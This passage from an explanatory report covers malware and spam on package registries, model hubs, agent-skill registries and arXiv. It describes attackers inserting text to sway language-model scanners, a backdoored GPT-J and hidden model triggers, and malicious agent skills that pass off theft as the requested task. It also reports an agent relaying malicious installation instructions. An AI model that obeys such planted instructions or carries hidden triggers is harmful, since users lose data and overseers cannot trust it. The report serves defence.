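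Scanners will share some mistakes, because they often flag the same suspicious-looking code. CHASE also reads only the files that run when someone installs or first loads a package, and about one in eight malicious packages hides its code elsewhere. Guo and colleagues found only a small gain from combining tools. The best combination correctly classified 97.2% of the packages in their test, against 96.3% for IntelGuard alone, and adding a tool that raised many false alarms could make the results worse than those of a good scanner alone. Layering is still the most promising approach, but a registry should first test the full combination on its own uploads.

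### How attackers adapt

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious npm packages they studied. They attribute this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication, which meant attackers had little to evade. In July 2026, npm began scanning new packages before release, so attackers may try to evade detection more often, and detection rates measured on older malware may prove too optimistic.

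Some attackers already disguise their code. Of the 92 malicious releases that the PyPI classifier caught at its strictest setting, 40 were disguised. Montaruli and colleagues made disguised copies of known malware and tested the classifier on them. It detected about 95% of the originals but only 24% of the disguised copies. After they added some disguised examples to its training data, it caught 87% of a new set.

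The improvement on real uploads was much smaller. Over 80 days, the retrained classifier caught six more disguised packages than the original and two fewer undisguised ones. Real attackers disguised their packages less than the researchers had prepared for, so the extra training will help more if attackers start disguising them more.

Attackers have also adapted to scanners that use language models. According to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, they exploit limits on how much code a model can read and include text intended to influence its verdict. To counter this, the researchers used a program that simplifies the code before the model reads it. Among the large files they tested, the program raised the share that the scanners could read to at least 98.8% and reduced the share of malware they missed to between 16% and 22%. In some set-ups, it also raised the false-positive rate by up to 1.7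 percentage points.

Defenders who run malware in sandboxes have adapted too. Wang and colleagues made their sandbox explore parts of a program that would not normally run during a test, and it then caught 99.9% of the known malware in their collection. They also found 112 harmless packages in the collection that had been mislabeled as malware, including 53 that did little more than print a message. Other teams had used the same data to train and test their scanners.

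Scanners thus need regular retraining and testing on recent uploads, which is a continuing expense for a registry.

### Did AI write it?

Early detectors of AI-written text were often wrong. In January 2023 OpenAI released one that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and it withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, researchers at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-written, though they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. Many of these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

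Some newer detectors are much better. When economists at the University of Chicago compared several in 2025, Pangram, the program that rated the RubyGems packages, made very few mistakes, whether by flagging human writing or by missing AI text. But if people had written all of arXiv's roughly 24,000 monthly submissions, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% would still flag 120 papers every month, and their authors would have no easy way to prove they wrote them. A preprint server with many authors who write in a second language should test a detector on those authors' papers before relying on it.

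Editing AI-generated text makes it harder to detect. In 2023, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google found that one detector caught 70% of machine-written passages, but under 5% once a program had reworded them. They proposed that AI companies keep a searchable record of what their models write, so that a detector could look for passages with a similar meaning. The method worked well in their tests but can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

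Greater accuracy also can't solve the problem of classifying work that combines human and AI contributions. If a researcher writes a paper in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to correct it, neither "human" nor "AI" fully describes the result. The same is true of code when a programmer accepts a few lines from a coding assistant and rewrites the rest.

Code offers detectors fewer stylistic clues than prose, because programmers follow shared conventions and often use tools that format their code automatically. In 2024, researchers found that five text detectors did poorly at distinguishing Python solutions written by people from those written by ChatGPT. Detectors trained on code do better. One from the University of California, Irvine, reached an F1 score of about 0.83 that year, which is still too unreliable for rejecting work automatically. Both tests are old by the standards of AI models,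 and detectors have to keep up with each new model's style.

Even software that perfectly detected AI authorship would be a poor test of quality. By spring 2026, nearly everyone who reported security flaws to the curl project seemed to be using AI, so rejecting AI-written reports would have meant rejecting most of the valid ones.

A maintainer deciding whether to accept a contribution learns more from running the code or checking the claimed flaw than from finding out whether AI wrote it. Authorship detectors can still help investigators, as Pangram did after the RubyGems flood, and projects may want to know about AI use for other reasons, such as copyright.

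## What is different about model hubs and agent-skill registries?

Malware scanners for packages examine code. Model files are mostly numbers, and many add-ons shared for AI agents are mostly plain language, so these scanners have much less code to examine.

### Files that can run code

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A model may have billions of them, stored in a file as tables called tensors. To use the model, a program reads the file and rebuilds the tables in memory. The file's format determines whether loading it is dangerous.

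Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for Python to follow. An instruction might create a table, fill it with numbers, or import a function and call it. Developers like pickle because it can save almost any Python object. But it puts hardly any limit on which functions a file can call, so an attacker can make a model that runs a harmful command as soon as somebody loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that runs some extra code and then loads the expected data.

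Hugging Face released the Safetensors format in 2022. According to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file has a short header that describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions, so the loading program only has to copy the numbers into place. A bug in that program could still be dangerous, but according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

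A scanner for pickle files has to find harmful instructions among many harmless ones, and it will sometimes miss one. Safetensors files contain no instructions, so switching to that format removes this kind of attack.

As a compromise, recent versions of PyTorch, the main software library for building models, by default let a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that about 15% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some other libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load. The researchers built a loader with a separate list for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

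### How much still uses pickle

In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. People downloaded from these repositories 2.1 billion times a month. But 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many people probably took the safe version. The other 400 million came from repositories with only pickle files.

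New models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure includes years of older models, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast overall use is falling. Safetensors is now the hub's default format, but some large publishers still use pickle. One OpenAI model that uses it had 7.2 million downloads a month.

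Developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle file as well for older software. Hugging Face could speed up the switch to safetensors by refusing new pickle uploads, though some developers would then have to rewrite the software that saves and loads their models.

### What scanning finds

Hugging Face scans every file whenever somebody changes a repository, and warns users if any looks unsafe, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It uses an ordinary antivirus program and a tool that lists the functions each pickle file imports. Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan models on the hub.

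*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners gives. This helps when only one scanner detects a threat, but one scanner's mistake is also enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe. The same study found that Hugging Face labelled two malicious test files "Safe" although none of the scanners supported their format. A label of "Not scanned" would have been more accurate.

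False alarms are common. Hugging Face had labelled 8,859 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied: 5,840 as "safe", 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that legitimately used a function that attackers also use. With a third of the labelled files marked "caution", users may well learn to ignore the label.

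Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, instead ran each model in a sandbox. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in six weeks of spring 2026, they found 41 malicious ones. Only two were real malware, and the names of most of the others suggest that people had uploaded them to test scanners. Hugging Face's scanning had flagged six of the 41 outright and one in part. In September, 29 were still online, including one of the two real malware models, which Hugging Face had flagged.

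By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned about 224,000 more models and found another 105 malicious ones, including two more pieces of real malware, for a total of four in about 329,000 models. Even counting the tests, about one model in 2,250 was malicious, compared with one release in 425 in Montaruli and colleagues' study of PyPI. An earlier study, *Models Are Codes* (2024), found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

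In a sample of 10,000 models, four ordinary scanners together flagged 565, but only eight of those were malicious. Ali and Case's tool caught five of the eight. In another test, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, though it misses the kinds of attack that sandboxes usually miss.

### What the numbers don't reveal

Suppose a company downloads a contract-translation model stored as safetensors. Loading it is safe, but the model may translate poorly, be someone else's work under a new name, or have been altered to mistranslate certain clauses. A programmer can read a suspicious line of code, but can't detect any of these problems by reading the model's weights.

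In 2023, Mithril Security edited an open model called GPT-J so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the moon. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that, under common assumptions in cryptography, whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a trigger that changes the model's answers and that no practical test of those answers will find.

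Testing can still catch poor models and crude tampering, but it takes computing time and covers only what testers thought to check. Users do much of this testing for popular models, while obscure ones may get none.

Exact copies of a model are easier to find because software can compare files. But further training or compression changes a model's weights, so the files no longer match. Many of these altered copies are useful, for example because they fit on a laptop, and a hub that deleted everything similar to an existing model would lose them too.

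No one seems to have published a count of duplicate or abandoned models on Hugging Face. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study by Osborne, Ding and Kirk, which found that over 70% of models had no downloads and that 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. Many of the unused models may be experiments or student exercises, which do little harm beyond cluttering search results. But because downloads are so concentrated, an attacker has a strong reason to get a fake model near the top of the rankings.

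### A fake model at number one

In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. It believes the download and like counts were almost certainly inflated, so the number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository.

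The uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The malware was not in the weights, so storing them as safetensors would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

Likes are as easy to fake as GitHub stars. Hugging Face could count likes only from accounts with some history. Or it could have staff check any new repository that reaches the trending list with a description copied from a well-known publisher. Honest people who adapt a model often copy its description too, but staff would need to check only the few repositories that reach the list.

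### Instructions as software

A skill is a folder that an AI agent uses to do a particular task, such as filing expense reports. Its main file gives plain-language instructions on when to use the skill and what to do, and the folder may also contain scripts. Registries of skills grew quickly in early 2026. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two counts of one marketplace, which had 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 9 March, the registry Skills.sh listed 86,800 skills and ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw, listed 18,412.

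Many skills contain no code. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills and found scripts in 44% of those on ClawHub but in only 12% to 16% of those from other sources. The hosts of OpenSourceMalware's podcast pointed out in July that a scanner built to find harmful code has nothing to examine in skills without code.

A skill's instructions are hard to judge because an agent often has good reason to read private files or use a password. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that a malicious skill can present theft as part of the task the user requested. Some legitimate skills also look alarming. A skill for testing a company's defences may describe real attacks, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that whether such a skill counts as malicious depends on context.

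Language models can read these instructions, but scanners give widely different results. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

### How many skills are malicious

The first big wave of malicious skills hit ClawHub. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on the registry, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Koi linked 335 of them to one campaign. Two broader studies, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), found a much lower share of skills to be malicious.

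| Source | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, ClawHub only | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Koi's figure is high partly because it describes one registry during an attack. The other two figures are minimums because they exclude malicious skills that the researchers' tools missed.

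A few attackers were responsible for much of the malicious activity. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity that *Do Not Mention This to the User* observed, and Unit 42, a security research team, describes a publisher who put the same malicious code in most of their skills. Registries could remove many bad skills at once by searching for close copies. Banning authors is less effective because *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names.

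### GitHub repositories aimed at agents

Island, which sells a secure browser to companies, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories belonging to an operation that had targeted human developers for years (*AgentBaiting*, 2026). Only about 1,400 of them had an AI theme, and more than 800 of those posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to other software. OpenSourceMalware's July 2026 podcast notes overstated this research when they described "6,000+ malicious GitHub repos" that targeted AI agents.

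The repositories imitated real projects, and their instructions led to a download that installed password-stealing malware. Island also found more than 600 listings for them in public registries of skills and MCP servers. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries had copied the attackers' installation instructions onto their own pages.

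When Island asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to find free tools, each found one of the malicious repositories. Claude Code recommended a legitimate project but also passed on installation instructions from a malicious one. In other runs it noticed the problem and refused. Island published too few examples to estimate how often agents make this mistake.

Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 repositories across the whole operation, so the figure doesn't show how many people or agents fell for the fake skills.

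### What the registries changed

After the first wave, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal (2026) uses a language model to summarise what a skill does, including what its instructions could make an agent do. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). It also rescans skills daily, in case a harmless one turns malicious. In June, it announced that the chip company NVIDIA would help with screening.

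These checks flag too much to be a useful guide. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data from March, VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had checked, and ClawHub's own scanner had flagged 42%. Both figures are about three times the share that Koi found malicious during the February campaign. The checks also miss some malicious skills. In three registries that said they had protections, *MalSkills* found 262 malicious skills that nobody had reported. OpenClaw tells users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

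Some registries are also vulnerable because they link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting them. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have taken over. They reserved the account names to prevent this and advised the registries to host the skills themselves, as ClawHub does.

Looking at the project around a skill could reduce false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged skills with the rest of their GitHub repositories, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This cost about one cent per skill. The sample left out ClawHub, where skills come without a surrounding repository, and the researchers checked only 18 repositories by hand. The method would also be weaker against attackers like those Island found, who copied real projects to make their repositories look convincing.

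## If bad packages get in, how can the harm be limited?

Some bad packages will get through, however good the checks are. They do nothing until somebody's tools download them. This happens when a person or an AI agent asks for the wrong package, or when their software automatically fetches a bad new version of a package they already use.

### Asking for the wrong package

A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python needs the package tabula-py, but an AI model may recommend "tabula", an unrelated tool last updated in 2012 (Schipper, 2026, *Slopsquatting*). That package is harmless, but anyone who installed it would have run any code its author had put there. Attackers were registering misspellings of popular names long before language models existed. Cluttered search results, like the 82 RubyGems packages that matched "mcp", also make mistakes more likely.

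Slopsquatting relies instead on package names that AI models invent. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these names. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks, some from the question site Stack Overflow and others based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected the packages in the models' install instructions, asked the models which packages their code needed, and checked every name against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

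An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if models keep repeating it. In one study, researchers reran 500 requests that had produced invented names, ten times each. Of those names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did.

Those models are long out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek's open model was now about as accurate as the commercial ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, just over half of which were one character away from a real package's name.

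Churilov's models had to answer from memory, and stronger models have come out since. Models that can look packages up should do better. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. When the models could look things up, this fell to 11.5%.

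A careful programmer or agent has to check who published a package and whether it does the job, as well as whether it exists. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for invented names. Half of the names it flagged already belonged to packages on PyPI, and those packages were poor imitations of well-known projects.

### Has slopsquatting hurt anyone?

Attackers have put malware under names that AI models suggest, but there is little proof that they chose the names for that reason. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names had hosted malware before the test. The models may have learned those names from packages that once existed.

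Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 package names that the models invented, and one of those 25 packages is known to have carried malware. The danger from any one request still looks small. The models put an invented name in about 3% of their answers, so if all the names came up equally often, about one answer in 76,000 would have recommended the malicious package. The risk may be higher, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the other registered packages.

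Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed online for six months. In that time, somebody registered one of the 104 names, with an empty package. Names that stayed private were registered at about the same rate. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest effect, but attackers were clearly not rushing to use the list.

PhantomRaven is the best-known alleged slopsquatting attack. Koi Security found 126 malicious npm packages in 2025, with more than 86,000 installs, and believes the attacker chose names that AI models invent. One was "unused-imports", a shortened form of the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". But a person could also forget the first part of that name, and Koi's report includes no test of whether models recommend the shortened one. Koi also says some victims followed an AI's advice, but doesn't explain how it knows. Other names on its list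 look more like guesses at the names of companies' private packages. Slopsquatting is therefore unproven in this case, as it is in the npm campaign of August 2026.

Harmless experiments give better evidence that slopsquatting could work. The security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an invented package name, huggingface-cli, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. Alibaba had copied the package's install command into one of its public guides.

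In January 2026, Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a package name that an AI model had apparently made by merging the names of two real tools (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). The name first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written skills for agents, and people had copied it into 237 GitHub repositories, most of which were direct copies of the original. After the first day, when most downloads come from scanners and mirrors, the package got 12 downloads in five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but 12 is very few for a name in so many repositories.

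### Agents that install without asking

A person who follows a bad recommendation may notice that the package has no description or was first released yesterday, but an agent may install it seconds after reading the name. The package can then use whatever access the agent has.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a test by researchers at an Israeli startup. They examined files that companies put on their websites to help AI systems use their products. On 120 of the 6,214 sites, a file pointed to an unregistered package or web domain. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when run. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The records showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were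 involved.

The mistakes in this case were in the companies' own instructions, not invented by a model. An agent has good reason to trust those instructions, and its user may never read them. Many copies of the same agent will also tend to make the same mistake when they read the same file.

In principle, an agent could be more careful than a person, because it can check a package's age, publisher and downloads in almost no time. Its developers would have to make it run these checks before every install.

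### What a registry can do after upload

PyPI's quarantine lets administrators act before they are sure a project is malicious, because they can restore the project if the report was wrong (PyPI, 2024).

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to AI models, shows how much a fast response matters. According to PyPI (2026), the first report arrived 79 minutes after attackers uploaded malicious versions, and the project was in quarantine 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM usually had about 1,700 installs a minute, and 40% to 50% of them fetched the newest version automatically. At that rate, there would have been between 100,000 and 130,000 downloads of the malicious versions before the quarantine.

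PyPI now gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger a quarantine before an administrator steps in. That happened with Telnyx, another package that attackers compromised that month. Since a quarantine covers the whole project, it also stops people from installing earlier, harmless versions.

PyPI (2025) also publishes each project's status (active, archived or quarantined) in a form that software can read. An installer can show users why a package is unavailable, and a mirror, which keeps its own copy of the registry, can stop offering it. These measures don't help people who have already installed the package.

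A package release on PyPI can contain several files, and projects used to be able to add more at any time. Somebody who stole a project's credentials could have added a malicious file to an old release that people trusted. PyPI knew of no such attack, but in July 2026 it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Some projects had been adding files to old releases to support new versions of Python. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release, so the rule should inconvenience very few people.

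With staged publishing, a project's automated system uploads a release, which goes public only after a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A thief who has only a publishing token (a password for automated uploads) can't approve a release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI. The attacker had only a token in six of them and had the maintainer's account in the rest, where staged publishing might not have helped. npm already offers staged publishing, while PyPI is waiting for a common standard. Approving each release would be a nuisance for projects that publish hundreds a day, and it wouldn't stop people who publish malware from their own accounts.

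Reserved namespaces make it harder to register a misleading name. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, such as @ember, and nobody else can publish under it. Four of the 104 names that all five models invented began with @ember, so attackers could not have used them. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, puts every package in a registered namespace.

PyPI has no such prefixes for most projects, but it prohibits some names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 invented Python package names, its security team replied that 41 of them could still be registered under existing rules. npm also replaces the malware it removes with placeholders so that nobody can reuse the names.

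Registries could go further by regularly testing popular models and blocking the package names they invent. Churilov estimates that a test of similar size would cost about $1,160, which even a small registry could afford. But blocking a name also keeps honest projects from using it, and models tend to invent names that a real project might want.

In an emergency, a registry can stop accepting new accounts, as RubyGems did in May 2026, though this doesn't affect accounts that attackers already control.

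### How a cooldown chooses a release

Quarantine works only after somebody notices a bad release, and by then many users may have it. Most projects are set to automatically accept new versions of the packages they depend on, according to earlier research cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). A cooldown makes a developer's tool ignore releases younger than a set number of days, which gives other people time to find any malware first.

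Bundler, the tool that installs the packages a Ruby project needs, added a cooldown in June 2026. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a project sets a seven-day cooldown and needs a package whose available versions are 2.3 (40 days old), 2.4 (nine days old) and 2.5 (two days old). Bundler reads the publication times from RubyGems, ignores 2.5 and chooses the newest remaining version that meets the project's other requirements, here 2.4.

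If every suitable version is too new, Bundler stops and shows the programmer how to override the cooldown. So a package registered yesterday under an invented name would not install unless the programmer chose to override the cooldown.

Many projects have a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package they use. Bundler installs those versions however new they are, so a cooldown matters only when a project adds or updates a package. Some older and private servers don't provide publication times, and Bundler accepts versions that lack one. A company can exempt its own server by setting that server's cooldown to zero.

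Tools for other languages have added similar features. The dates and defaults in the table come from Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), Santos-Grueiro, and Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks*, which described the installers' cooldowns as generally off by default in June.

| Tool | Language | Cooldown in days available since | Default |
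|---|---|---|---|
| Bundler | Ruby | June 2026 | Off |
| npm | JavaScript | February 2026 | Off |
| pnpm | JavaScript | September 2025 | One day, from version 11 |
| uv | Python | December 2025 | Off |
| pip | Python | April 2026 | Off |
| Dependabot, which proposes updates | Many | July 2025 | Three days, except for security updates |

Defaults matter more than features, because many programmers will never change the setting. Those who try may struggle to find it, since Nesbitt counted at least 14 names for it. Even pnpm's default is lenient, because it allows a newer release if no older one fits.

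### How long to wait

People usually find malicious releases of popular packages quickly. Nesbitt reports that William Woodruff, a programmer who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, looked at ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week.

In Santos-Grueiro's more precise study, the 12 attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day cooldown 40, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first day. An optional pnpm rule that checks a release's provenance and similar records against those of earlier releases flagged 17. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has advised developers to wait at least three hours before updating, which would have avoided a little under half of the releases.

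These results probably overstate the benefit of cooldowns somewhat, because they come from discovered and reported attacks. They also cover only packages that attackers had taken over. Malware in obscure packages can last much longer. In 2017, 11 malicious packages stayed on PyPI for about three months, and PhantomRaven ran from August to October 2025. A one-week cooldown would not have protected people who came across those packages later.

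Still, takeovers accounted for nearly all the downloads in Databricks' study, so cooldowns work best against the attacks that cause most of the exposure. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that time is "a pretty weak proxy" for trust, since malware can outlast any waiting period. Sonatype sells a competing form of protection, but it is right that an old package isn't necessarily safe.

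### If everybody waits

A cooldown seems to depend on somebody else installing the release first. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. If everybody waited seven days and only victims could discover an attack, it would go unnoticed until they all installed the release on the eighth day.

In carlana's forum thread about the essay, Woodruff accepted that cooldowns are a form of free-riding. But Woodruff said that people who wait rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly, rather than on other maintainers. According to Woodruff, scanning companies detected the attack on LiteLLM without needing anyone to fall victim first.

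This is a good answer for most attacks, because scanners can download a release as soon as it is public, whether or not anyone else installs it. But an engineer found the backdoor in xz Utils because he was already running the new version. If everyone had waited, it might have taken longer to find. Universal cooldowns would therefore lose some discoveries, though probably far fewer than Paterson fears.

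*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, an essay that quad shared on the same forum, proposes phased rollouts. A new release would reach a small share of users first and then gradually more, so the risk wouldn't fall only on people who never changed a setting. A registry could also hold back every release for a day while scanners examined it. gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers a similar 48-hour delay to anyone who chooses it. Delaying releases at the server would avoid having to configure each project separately, which is Paterson's other complaint.

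### When waiting is dangerous

A cooldown delays fixes as well as malware. If version 2.5 in the Bundler example fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, a seven-day cooldown leaves the project exposed for another five days. The programmer can set the cooldown to zero for one update, but has to know about the fix first.

Software can handle some of these cases automatically. Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown. Hex, a tool for Elixir, lifts the cooldown for a package when the version in use has a public security warning, according to Nesbitt. Bundler and the main Python installers would be safer with a similar exception. When a tool lacks one, a cooldown of one to three days seems better than a week for most projects, because the extra days add little protection.

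### Collections that people review first

Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has long separated publishing from distribution. When a programmer releases a new version of a tool, Debian's users don't get it until a Debian maintainer has packaged it. The package then goes into a collection called unstable and usually moves to another, testing, after two to ten days. The stable version, which most servers use, gets updates through a separate process. CRAN, the main collection of packages for the statistics language R, runs automatic checks on submissions, and volunteers look at new packages before accepting them.

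Curation protects well against floods and invented names. Installing a package name that an AI model invented will fail on Debian, because no maintainer has packaged anything under that name. A spammer also can't add thousands of packages in a day.

Review is less reliable against a skilled attacker. Nesbitt expects reviewers to notice a suspicious script, but their checks seldom cover all the source code. The xz backdoor got through Debian's review and reached both unstable and testing, but the delay before packages enter the stable version kept it from reaching users there.

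Users of curated collections get improvements late. In yossarian's forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, one commenter describes reporting a bug and learning that the original authors had fixed it nine months earlier.

The big registries also receive far too much for this kind of review. PyPI gets between 8,000 and 24,000 new projects a month, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,000 to 6,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of roughly 13 to 40 people, not counting updates. At npm's volume, the same review would take about 940 people working eight hours every day. Fifteen minutes is also too short to find a well-hidden backdoor.

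A company can instead curate only the packages it uses. It can have its programmers and agents install packages through its own server, which offers only approved ones. This suits agents particularly well, because if an agent makes up a package name, it gets an error. Somebody at the company still has to approve each addition, and a useful package by an unknown author may wait a long time for approval.

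## How have preprint servers, encyclopaedias and question sites responded?

Moderators at arXiv check papers before they go online, so a flood of submissions reaches them first. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv counted 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. In cs.AI, the category for AI research, submissions grew more than sixfold in two years, according to the biologist Avasthi (2026).

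### Judging a paper at a glance

About 300 volunteers moderate arXiv. Ralph Wijers, then chair of its editorial council, told Physics Today that as a moderator he had spent about 30 seconds on each paper and could spare no more than half an hour a day. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, calls this "career review" in an interview with Singh (2025). Moderators knew their field and the people in it, so they could usually tell quickly whether an author had engaged with earlier research.

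Moderators now learn much less from a quick look at a submission. According to Ginsparg, the abstract and even single paragraphs of a machine-written paper can seem reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the argument. Checking the submissions of September 2026 would take 336 hours at 30 seconds each, or a little over an hour per moderator, but nearly 3,400 hours at five minutes each, or about 11 hours per moderator. Reading more carefully could therefore add far more work than the doubling of submissions did.

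arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable until 2023 and has risen sharply since, mainly because of new submitters, Ginsparg told Singh. By July 2026 the number of papers held back for a closer look was rising faster still, according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, in CERN Courier (2026).

Smaller servers have similar trouble. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) reports that the engineering server's moderators declined roughly half of that year's submissions after a surge of AI-generated spam. But they also posted nearly 1,200 papers, up from about 640 in 2024, so the number of acceptable submissions grew too.

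### Peer review first for surveys and opinions

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before being submitted (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Review articles survey earlier research and position papers argue for an opinion, so neither needs new results, which makes them among the easiest papers to write with a language model. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv had never normally accepted either kind and described the change as firmer enforcement of old rules.

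### How endorsement works

On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped treating an academic email address as enough to qualify a first-time author, who may now also need an endorsement. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, had seen how easily chatbots could steer outsiders to the site. When his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, it produced a professional-looking paper with no real content and explained how to submit it.

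When a new author who needs an endorsement starts a submission, arXiv sends them a code to give to an established author in the same field. The established author enters the code on arXiv's site and approves or declines the request. One approval is enough. Endorsers must have written a certain number of arXiv papers in the field, and only papers between three months and five years old count. The three-month minimum prevents people from endorsing others soon after posting their first papers.

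arXiv endorsers should know the author or see the paper. They need to judge whether the paper suits the field and whether the author knows the basics, but not whether the work is correct. arXiv can suspend their right to endorse, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Some newcomers can skip this step. According to *Math Endorsement*, for example, arXiv may automatically endorse people in mathematics who have an institutional email address and have already co-authored a paper on the site. This helps doctoral students who have published there with a supervisor.

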